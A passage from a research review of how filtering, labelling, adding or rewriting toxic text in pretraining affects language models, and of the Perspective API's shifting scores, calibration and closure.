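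The best evidence for this argument concerns dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining corpus produced models that lacked this knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, and that the effect grew with model size. Token filtering might also remove less harmless text, since a whole page would no longer be dropped for one rude sentence. The paper's results suggest that filtering and later safety training can reinforce each other.

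Toxicity may be harder to filter out than technical knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* contrasts its own success with two studies of filtering for toxic and other harmful text, in which filtered models that had also received safety training were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. This is possibly because a model can't easily work out a laboratory procedure it has never read, but can assemble an insult from ordinary words. The most strictly filtered model in Welbl and colleagues' experiment still wrote flagged text for 41% of toxic prompts. Sam and colleagues found that, before instruction tuning and under ordinary sampling, a model trained only on safe text was the least safe of those they compared, although they measured willingness to complete harmful requests and not rudeness.

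Developers also disagree about whether a cleaner corpus reduces the cost of later safety training. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which proposes rewriting toxic passages instead of deleting them, claims that it does. But Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. That could happen if a model needs some familiarity with abuse to learn what to avoid. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes a similar view of toxic text but suggests that developers may still need to filter out especially harmful examples.

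Meta released Llama 2's parameters, so it had more reason than DeepMind to worry about what users might do with an uncorrected model. It still chose not to remove toxic text, for reasons close to those in the Gopher paper. It wanted the model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and to avoid accidentally filtering out some demographic groups. It told developers to add their own safeguards before deploying the pretrained model.

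Google has since moved towards filtering before pretraining. *Gemini* (2023) reports removing harmful content from the pretraining text according to Google's own policies. *Gemma 2* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models, reports "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining text to make both the pretrained and the fine-tuned models less likely to produce harmful content. The policies for Gemma 2 cover hate speech and harassment as well as sexual material, a broader target than the explicit pages that SafeSearch removed for Gopher. Neither description gives the classifier or the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google's filters also remove harmless text in AAE or about gay people.

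## Later experiments that removed, labelled or added toxic text

Developers rarely publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without a filter. Four studies since 2023 have made such comparisons for toxic or harmful text, each treating the text differently. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues removed it, as Welbl and colleagues had done. Prabhumoye and colleagues kept and labelled it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added more of it, and in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote it.

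| Study | Treatment | Largest model (parameters) | Grader of the output | Tests involving identity groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Removal | 1.5 billion | Perspective | Prompts naming genders, races and religions |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | Labelling | 8.3 billion | Perspective | Detecting offensive posts |
| Li and colleagues | Addition | 1 billion | Perspective | Prompts about 13 groups |
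| Maini and colleagues | Rewriting and labelling | 1.7 billion | Not named in the main text | None reported |

None of the four studies tested African American English (AAE). The prompts about identity groups measure only how toxic the continuations are, so a model that avoided writing about a group would score well. The experiments therefore cannot show whether any of the methods prevents the losses that Welbl and colleagues measured on AAE and on text about women.

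### Removing text at several thresholds

Longpre and colleagues started from the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, web pages and computer code, and from C4 without its blocklist. They removed documents that scored above one of five Perspective thresholds and trained a model on each remaining corpus. For C4 they also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06. Each model trained for the same number of steps, on about 185 billion tokens.

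The table gives the results for C4. The columns for non-toxic and toxic prompts show the probability of toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts. The column for identity prompts shows the average share of continuations that Perspective flagged. The last two columns show the change relative to the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Text kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Detecting toxicity | Answering questions |
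|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | 50% | 88% | 4.8% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 42% | 85% | 3.9% | – | – |
| 0.95 | 98% | 42% | 84% | 3.9% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 40% | 81% | 3.1% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 35% | 71% | 2.4% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 30% | 65% | 1.8% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 20% | 55% | 1.2% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Blocklist | 79% | 32% | 75% | 2.3% | −1.8% | – |

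Removing only the documents with Perspective scores above 0.7, a far higher threshold than any DeepMind tested, lowered the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts from 85% to 71%. Documents scored as very likely to be toxic therefore account for a good part of the effect.

The thresholds are not comparable between the two studies. In DeepMind's copy of C4, only 0.6% of documents scored 0.5 or more, but Longpre and colleagues' filter at 0.5 removed 24% of the text. Their copy still contained the pages that the blocklist would have removed. They also seem to have measured the amount of text rather than the number of documents, because the blocklist removed 21% of their corpus, which matches the share of tokens it removed in Dodge and colleagues' audit, where it removed 7.6% of documents. Toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average, so they make up a larger share of the text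 than of the documents. It is unclear whether these differences explain the whole gap.

On C4, the blocklist lowered toxicity scores about as much overall as the Perspective filter at 0.7, although it removed more text (21% against 14%). On the Pile, it led to lower toxicity on toxic prompts than even the strictest Perspective filter (76% against 78%), while removing less text. Because the blocklist does not use Perspective to choose documents, the improvement in Perspective scores is less circular. But swearwords strongly raise Perspective scores, so a model that swears less will get lower scores whichever filter its developers used.

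### Detection and general ability

Longpre and colleagues measured how well each model detected toxicity by fine-tuning it on three collections of labelled posts and testing it on held-out posts from the same collections. They used the collections' own labels, not Perspective scores. The strictest filter reduced performance most on DynaHate, a collection designed to mislead classifiers. In DynaHate's final round, AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6 (random guessing scores 50). On the other two collections, AUC fell by less than two points.

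The smaller changes in detection are less certain, because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per filter and their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ. On Social Bias Frames, unfiltered C4 scored 91.2 in the first set and 93.1 in the second. The inverse filter scored 93.2, which is 2.0 points above the first figure but only 0.1 above the second. The drop on DynaHate is much larger than the difference between the two sets, and Welbl and colleagues also found a fall in detection.

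Question answering got worse as the filter became stricter. The researchers suggest that the models may have had less text to learn from. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the inverse filter removed 8% of C4 and raised performance by 1.7%, and a quality filter removed 54% and raised it by 0.7%.

The quality filter was the classifier Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Longpre and colleagues were surprised to find that filtering with it also made their models more toxic, raising a combined measure of toxic output by 7% to 11% across the four thresholds.

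Books may be part of the explanation. In the Pile, they contained more profanity and sexual material than any other source the researchers examined, yet the quality classifier rated them highly. A filter that favours literary text could therefore expose a model to more insults and sexual content. Removing books from the Pile lowered the combined measure by 6%, and removing Wikipedia raised it by 4%.

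But removing the *highest*-quality 27% of C4 also raised the measure, by about 10%, and an excess of books cannot explain that. The unfiltered model may have scored unusually low in this comparison. Its rate on identity prompts is 3.4% in the quality results and 3.9% in the toxicity results. Using its score from the toxicity results as the baseline would cut the rise under the strictest quality filter from about 10% to about 4%. The experiment is good evidence that a quality filter does not remove toxicity, but weaker evidence that it adds any.

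Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize detection during pretraining and curb toxic output afterwards, which is similar to the Gopher paper's argument for later mitigation. They did not test any later method on their own models.

### Telling the model which text is toxic

Prabhumoye and colleagues, at NVIDIA, wanted a model to see toxic text and know that it was toxic. They put a label, based on Perspective's score, in front of some of the 2,000-token passages in their corpus. They tried two kinds of label:

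- **A number.** Passages scoring 0.5 or more began with "toxicity: 0.5", and passages below 0.1 began with "toxicity: 0.1".
- **An instruction.** The same passages began with a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post."

With the instructions, they labelled 90% of the passages in each group, which left about 65% of the whole corpus unlabelled. When testing the model, they could put the non-toxic label before a prompt to ask for a polite continuation.

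The comparison models were trained on a filtered corpus, in which milder passages replaced the 4% of passages that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. The table gives the probability of toxicity over all prompts in RealToxicityPrompts for models trained on 150 million passages.

| Training text and prompt | 357 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35% | 37% | 35% |
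| Toxic passages replaced | 30% | 31% | 28% |
| Instruction labels, ordinary prompt | 33% | 34% | 30% |
| Instruction labels, non-toxic instruction in prompt | 14% | 14% | 11% |

Labelling beat filtering only when the prompt contained the label. With ordinary prompts, the filtered models were less toxic at every size. A stricter filter also reduced labelling's advantage. For a 357-million-parameter model trained on fewer passages, replacing all passages with toxicity scores above 0.35 reduced the toxicity figure to 23%, compared with 15% for labels with the instruction.

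The researchers did not give the unlabelled models the same instruction, so some of the improvement could come from asking politely, which had also helped DeepMind's chatbot. But the wording of the prompt was not the only cause, because the models' response also depended on how many harmless passages carried labels. With labels on 11% of the lowest-scoring passages instead of 90%, the smallest model's figure rose from 14% to 25%.

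Number labels worked nearly as well as instructions, at 17% for the smallest model and 16% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Labelling each passage with its exact Perspective score, such as 0.67, worked much less well than using only two values.

Labels also did little harm to other abilities, as average accuracy on five general tests stayed within about 1.5% of the unlabelled models'. The largest model's AUC for detecting offensive posts rose from 54.7 with unchanged training text to 61.7 with labelled text and 61.0 with filtered text. The smallest models' AUCs were all close to 50, which is chance level, so their gains and losses in detection are weak evidence of what they had learned.

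Li and colleagues later repeated both labelling methods with a one-billion-parameter model. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, instruction labels reduced toxicity from 41 to 19 on a 100-point scale. On RealToxicityPrompts, they reduced it only from 31 to 30. One possible reason is that they labelled C4, which contains much less toxic text than NVIDIA's corpus, so few of their training examples had the toxic label.

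Google used a related method for PaLM 2, a language model it released in 2023, inserting control tokens that marked toxicity into part of the pretraining text. According to *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), an audit of the model, Google's technical report mentions using Perspective scores in training. The auditors found that Perspective scores and PaLM 2's own safety ratings were correlated across 12,700 texts. They suspect that poor calibration in Perspective led to poor calibration in PaLM 2. The correlation alone does not establish this, since any two reasonable toxicity classifiers should agree to some extent.

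Labelling keeps African American English in the training text even when Perspective overestimates its toxicity. But the model might then learn to associate the dialect with the toxic label and avoid it when a prompt asks for polite text. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's biases could affect their method, but they did not test for this.

### Adding text from 4chan

Li and colleagues, at Harvard, argue that a model may need a good deal of toxic text in order to represent toxicity clearly. A language model stores information about a text as a long list of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers call this overlap entanglement. For a concept *i* with direction *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, a vector of length 1, it is

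*E*<sub>*i*</sub> = max<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> | *v*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub> |

The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

√[ (*N* − *M*) ÷ ((*N* − 1)*M*) ]

The researchers first trained very small models with 12 features in four dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43. When they made the sequences containing one group of features rare, those features became more entangled than the rest. As they added more of those sequences, the entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on clean text will have a toxicity direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity will also disturb those concepts.

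To test this on language, the researchers trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. The posts made up between 5% and 25% of the text, depending on the mixture. The researchers trained two models for each mixture and kept the amount of C4 constant, so that adding posts did not reduce the amount of clean text.

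They then reduced toxicity by steering, which works as follows:

1. For each attention head, a small component of the model, a linear classifier learns to recognise toxic text from the head's activity.
2. The researchers pick the 30 heads whose classifiers are most accurate.
3. While the model writes, a program shifts the activity of those heads in the non-toxic direction, by a small, medium or large amount.

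They also tried a polite instruction in the prompt and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. Perspective scored continuations of 3,000 prompts from each test on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

| Training text and later method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
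| C4, polite instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, polite instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
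| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was clearly more toxic than the C4 model before any correction, but less toxic after each correction was applied to both. The benefit was largest when 4chan made up around 10% to 15% of the training text, and shrank beyond that.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength favours the 4chan model, because strong steering raised its loss by 0.61 but the C4 model's by only 0.28. It is fairer to compare them at similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts. With strong steering, the C4 model had a loss of 2.88 and scored 13.3, so the 4chan model no longer had an advantage on that test. It still had one on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), and on both tests with weak steering.

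The DPO results support the argument better. Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half as high with 4chan text as without it, at almost the same loss. The benefit was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good answers, where toxicity was 25.8 with 4chan text and 28.0 without it.

The evidence that toxicity became easier for the model to represent is weaker. The classifiers for individual heads were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the C4 model. Li and colleagues also attacked their models with automatically generated prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the C4 model, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 attacks on each.

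The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. The C4 model's list included "Gay" and "rapper", and the 4chan model's list included "Jew" and "Jews". This analysis was separate from the steering, and its classifiers were trained on Jigsaw comments, a type of data in which such words are more common in toxic text. But if the steering directions also associate these words with toxicity, steering would make a model less likely to mention these groups at all, and Perspective would give its text lower toxicity scores as a result.

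The results also do not show that developers should stop filtering ordinary web text. The C4 text in this experiment had already been filtered with the blocklist, and the mixture that worked best with steering was 10% 4chan posts. In Gopher's training text, by comparison, 0.8% of passages scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, took the opposite view, that a model should not learn from harmful text in its original form. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and rated web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. Their categories were broader than toxicity and included fraud, hacking and violence as well as abuse.

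They mainly measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, and did not measure toxicity scores. Before testing each model, they trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can undo a model's training to refuse.

| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
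| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus educational texts about why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Removal alone made the models slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Li and colleagues' reasoning is similar. The five-point rise is small, though, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

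Rewriting kept a page's information but changed how it was presented. One example turns the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The refusal dialogues are a different kind of addition because they show the model the behaviour that the test measures, so their benefit is better evidence for starting safety training early than for cleaning up text.

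The researchers also inserted a special tag at random points in unsafe passages. During generation, a search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Attack success fell to about 8% with the tags, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced them only in fine-tuning. The best model was trained on unsafe text with a warning attached, much as in Prabhumoye and colleagues' experiment.

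The harm ratings also contained errors. Llama 3.1, one of the language models the team tried, gave an article about motorised sunglasses a rating of 4, citing self-harm and radiation. The team chose other classifiers and used the higher of two ratings, which caught more unsafe pages but also marked more safe ones as harmful. The paper does not report whether these mistakes affected particular dialects or groups more often.

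### Whether the improvement lasts

Li and colleagues measured toxicity immediately after each correction, while Maini and colleagues measured attack success after further training on mathematics problems. This difference matters more than the apparent conflict between their conclusions. After safety training, all of Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly every harmful request. They differed only after the mathematics training, when the model pretrained on ordinary web text lost much more of its resistance than the others.

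Li's team did not test whether fine-tuning the corrected 4chan models on harmless text would bring the toxicity back. Steering also acts only while the model is running, so anyone with the parameters can leave it out and use a model that is more toxic than one trained on C4 alone.

A 2026 study by Sam and colleagues varied when safety-related text entered pretraining. Under ordinary sampling, models resisted attacks better after harmless fine-tuning if that text was included from the start or from 20% of the way through.

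*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed text from a field of knowledge instead of toxic text. The filtered models were only marginally worse than unfiltered ones at recognising text from that field, and the gap closed as the models grew. Models trained with whole documents removed did poorly when the researchers later taught them to refuse questions about the field, but models trained with individual tokens removed did as well as the unfiltered model or better. If filtering toxic text has similar effects, larger models may lose less of their ability to detect toxicity than the 1.5-billion-parameter models did.

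*Detoxification for LLM* tested rewriting on hate speech. A language model rewrote each text several times while a second model, trained on hate speech, indicated which words to suppress. The program kept the version that best combined low toxicity with similarity to the original meaning. Fine-tuning the largest GPT-2 model on the selected rewrites lowered its probability of toxicity on ToxiGen from 42% to 18%. The experiment did not include pretraining from scratch. The Detoxify classifier helped select the rewrites and also scored the model's output, so the study is circular in the same way as DeepMind's use of Perspective.

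## How Perspective changed, and what its closure leaves behind

Most of the experiments in the previous sections measured toxicity with Perspective, and some were run years apart. Jigsaw retrained the classifier repeatedly during that time and did not keep old versions available, so the same sentence could score 0.87 in one study and 0.01 in another. The service is due to close on 31 December 2026, and after that nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score new text with any version.

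### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect of retraining by sending the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts to Perspective again in February 2023. The original scores dated from September 2020 or earlier. The "second halves" in the table are the human-written endings of the original sentences.

| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
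| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of second halves | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, although their counts imply 46%.

Many of the changes look like corrections. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Prompts containing the words "black", "white" and "sex" often lost their toxic label. Most of the largest increases were for prompts with compound or unusual swearwords that the old version had missed. For example, one containing "assloads" rose from 0.14 to 0.60.

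A new design probably explains part of this. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes the new classifier, a single model for many languages that reads text as bytes, without first splitting it into words or pieces of words. Such a model should be less likely to mistake part of an unfamiliar word for a slur. DeepMind published its filtering experiment five months before this paper came out, so its filter probably had many of the errors that Jigsaw later reduced.

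The fall in toxic prompts does not prove that Perspective became more lenient in general. Gehman and colleagues had picked half of their sentences because the 2020 version scored them 0.5 or more, so many of them were sentences it had overrated. Any later version with different errors would lower many of those scores, even if it flagged as much ordinary text as before. Text written by language models is better evidence of leniency because nobody had selected it by its score, and it also usually scored lower in 2023.

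### Comparing scores from different dates

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University. HELM gives each model 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and collects five continuations of each. Each model's output had been scored when the model was added to the benchmark, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring in April 2023, less than six months after HELM's launch, changed the share of continuations counted as toxic for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

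Changes in rank exaggerate the problem. After rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place were less than two percentage points apart, so a small correction could move a model many places. The least toxic models hardly moved. The result is a good reason to distrust small differences in the ranking, but not evidence that HELM confused mild models with very toxic ones.

Retraining Perspective changes the scores of some texts more than others, so researchers cannot correct old scores by subtracting a constant. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.33 in its own paper and 0.24 when it was rescored a few months later, in 2023. The scores of the methods it had been compared with also fell, but by different proportions. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic than its paper had reported, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on mild text looked less toxic.

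Updating only some of the scores causes a further error. In most studies that use the test, researchers score new continuations but still sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 labels. The toxic group then includes thousands of prompts about football clubs and arthropods, which rarely lead to insults. For the five models in Gehman and colleagues' original study, this method gave lower toxicity than rescoring both prompts and continuations, especially on toxic prompts.

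These findings weaken one comparison in DeepMind's results. Welbl and colleagues copied their GPT-2 figures from the 2020 study, including those for GPT-2 with PPLM, the baseline for the claimed 6-fold and 17-fold reductions. If Perspective had become more lenient by the time they scored their own models, those reductions would be too large. For example, if the figure for GPT-2 with PPLM on toxic prompts had been 40% under the newer version instead of 49%, the 6-fold reduction would have been 5-fold. Nobody has measured the change between 2020 and 2021, so the size of the error is unknown. Rescoring the continuations that Gehman and colleagues had released would have avoided the problem.

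The comparison between DeepMind's standard and filtered models is safer because it uses no copied figures and the differences are large, such as 87% against 41% on toxic prompts. It would be unreliable only if DeepMind had scored the models with different versions of Perspective.

Retraining might also partly explain why Longpre and colleagues' filter, at a threshold of 0.5, removed so much more of C4 than Welbl and colleagues' figures suggest. The rescored prompts are not a random sample of web text, so they cannot show whether a change of version contributed.

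Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' output with the date it was scored, and rescore older output before comparing it with new results. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the scores of that set have changed.

### One tool as filter and judge

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for research that used or studied Perspective and identified 241 papers.

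| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Compared with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training text | 29 |
| Criticised as a tool | 18 |

Companies also used Perspective in work that may never have appeared in a paper. Jigsaw's engineering manager, Lucy Vasserman, told Tech Brew that companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data (*How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023).

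Hartmann and colleagues argue that using the same tool to filter the training text and score the model hides the tool's errors, since wrongly removing harmless pages can lower the model's toxicity score. Some researchers also trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then tested them against Perspective, so copying Perspective's errors improved a classifier's results.

The argument is sound in principle, but the survey does not measure how much harm this has done. *Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about the loop rest on qualitative evidence and the literature search. They leave measuring it to later work. Each paper in the survey has only one category, so the counts cannot be used to tell how many studies used Perspective in both roles, as Welbl and colleagues did. The 29 filtering papers also seem to be a mixed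 group, since in the accompanying archive they include PPLM, which steers an already trained model, and a dataset for detecting offensive Austrian German.

The paper cites Xu and colleagues as evidence that filtering with Perspective removes text by and about minorities from training corpora, but they detoxified an already trained GPT-2 rather than filtering a corpus. DeepMind's loss measurements are more direct evidence that such a filter does damage. They also show that other measurements can reveal errors that don't show up in the toxicity score.

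Rauh and colleagues identify a limitation that would remain even if Perspective made no mistakes. They distinguish harm done by a single output, such as a slur, from harm that appears only across many outputs. "He was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male may do harm over time. A classifier that scores one text at a time cannot detect this pattern. It also cannot detect that a filtered model has stopped writing about a group of people, because each text the model writes on other subjects may be polite.

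They also argue that rules for moderating people do not transfer automatically to language models. A moderation tool has to balance protecting readers against people's freedom to speak, but a model has no such freedom. Readers may also judge a reclaimed slur differently if they know that a machine wrote it. Perspective's definition of toxicity is fixed, so researchers cannot replace it with one suited to models.

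### What a score of 0.7 means

Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as "calibrated and intended to reflect the probability of the given text being toxic". Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised them on a set in which half the texts were toxic. Both descriptions can be true if calibration is relative to a particular collection of texts, since a score can be an accurate probability for the balanced set but far too high for ordinary web pages.

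Suppose that a score *s* is a correct probability in the balanced set. In a collection where a share *q* of the texts is toxic, the chance that a text with that score is toxic is

*sq* ÷ [*sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)]

This assumes that the collections differ only in how much toxic text they contain, and that the classifier separates toxic from harmless text equally well in both.

| Score | Half of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 2% toxic |
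|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 16% |

A text that scores 0.5, the usual threshold, is no more likely to be toxic than a random text from the same collection. If 2% of the texts were toxic, a text would need a score of 0.98 to have a 50% chance of being toxic.

Another interpretation is that the score is the share of readers who would find a text toxic. According to modsys, a website that appears to reproduce Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten people would call the comment toxic. But *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 Americans in which only half of the participants agreed that comments were toxic when Perspective rated them 90% likely to be. In a pilot with 80 comments from each tenth of the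 scale, the overall verdict was "not toxic" in every band below 0.7. If the score equalled the share of readers, the verdict should have changed at 0.5.

The dispute matters more for interpreting results than for filtering. A filter removes whatever scores above its threshold, so it depends on how the classifier ranks documents. But there is no special justification for labeling web text "toxic" when it scores 0.5 or more. The estimate that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents are toxic, for example, is the share of documents that score at or above this arbitrary cutoff. The probability of toxicity depends on the same cutoff, because it counts the continuations that reach it.

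### The first 501 characters

Hartmann and colleagues report a 501-character limit that did not appear in Perspective's published documentation. They cite a study of music on a cybercrime forum, which found the limit while scoring song lyrics. According to the copy of the documentation on modsys, Perspective can return a separate score for each sentence of a longer comment, which adds to the uncertainty about the limit.

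A limit of 501 characters, or somewhat more than 100 English tokens, would not affect the standard version of RealToxicityPrompts, in which continuations have at most 20 tokens. Most of the 100-token continuations in DeepMind's longer test would also fit. The limit would affect filtering more, because the average C4 document has about 430 tokens and Prabhumoye and colleagues scored passages of 2,000.

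Whether the limit affected a filter depends on how the researchers submitted long documents. Welbl and colleagues do not explain whether they sent whole pages or divided them, or how they combined the scores if they divided them. Each method would have produced a different corpus:

- **Whole pages, with the limit in force.** The filter would have judged pages by their openings and kept any abuse further down.
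- **Pieces, using the highest score.** One rude passage would have removed a whole page, so long pages would have been at greater risk, as they were with C4's blocklist.
- **Pieces, using the average score.** A short insult on a long, polite page would have had little effect.

DeepMind's most strictly filtered model still produced flagged text, but this uncertainty also makes that output weak evidence that a model can assemble insults from polite text alone. If the filter examined only the openings of pages, the model could have learned some of its insults directly from the rest of those pages.

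Until the service closes, anyone who still has access could test the limit by placing an insult after the 501st character. The result would apply only to the current version, not to the one DeepMind used.

### The closure and the archive

Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped accepting requests for access and higher usage limits after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service.

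Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive of Perspective scores collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026. It covers 77 datasets with 6.16 million records, of which Perspective scored 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages Perspective does not support. Each scored record has scores for toxicity and five related categories, including threats and insults, and the time of scoring. Perspective does not disclose which version produced a score, so the time is the best available substitute for a version number.

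The archive includes scores from Perspective's 2026 version for RealToxicityPrompts, Civil Comments and the template sentences that Dixon and colleagues used to test identity terms. Researchers can use it to compare a new classifier with that version on the same texts, and to check whether that version still gives high scores to harmless sentences containing "gay". The archive contains identifiers for the texts but not the texts, so researchers must also obtain the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

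C4 is not among the 77 datasets and, with about 365 million documents, is roughly 60 times the size of the whole archive. After the closure, nobody will be able to filter C4 again with Perspective, or add a new model to a Perspective-based benchmark and compare it fairly with the old ones. Even before the closure, nobody could repeat DeepMind's experiment exactly, because Jigsaw had replaced the version of Perspective used to filter the corpus. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and the instructions it gave to raters, which would make some of this work repeatable.

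### The replacements

No replacement offers the same measurement. The table is based on Hartmann and colleagues' comparison.

| Tool | Who defines toxicity | Whether the model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through the labelled comments used for training | Not if researchers keep a copy |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI, in 13 fixed categories | Yes, behind an unchanged name |
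| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Whoever writes the instructions | Not if researchers keep a copy, but the instructions can |

Detoxify is the closest substitute, but it covers seven languages to Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's service is free, as Perspective was, but it also makes researchers just as dependent on one company. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let users supply their own definition of harmful text, so two studies using the same model can measure different things, and readers can check whether they did only if both publish their definitions.

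Hartmann and colleagues did not test how accurate these tools are. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, compared Perspective with GPT-3, which they prompted with a few examples of toxic and harmless text. On their test of 250 sentences, GPT-3 had an F1 score of 0.61 and Perspective had 0.08. Perspective's low score was expected because they had written most of the sentences to defeat it.

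GPT-3's result is less impressive than it looks, because 72.4% of the sentences were toxic by the researchers' own ratings. Calling every sentence toxic would have given an F1 score of 0.84. Of the sentences GPT-3 flagged, 73% were toxic, about the same share as random flagging would have given. On 1,000 tweets from an independent test of hate speech detection, the two systems scored similarly, with 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.48 for Perspective. Perspective also flagged all 18 harmless sentences that contained swearwords, and GPT-3 flagged 83% of them.

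Today's language models are far more capable than GPT-3, but nearly all of those Törnberg tested were still biased against African American English.

Using a fixed copy of a classifier would keep its scores from changing but would not remove the circularity, as the use of Detoxify in *Detoxification for LLM* showed. Hartmann and colleagues recommend against using the same tool to label training data and grade the models trained on it. For new evaluations, they advise using human labels where possible, and otherwise calibrated classifiers that anyone can download. They recommend using the archived Perspective scores only for comparisons with older work.
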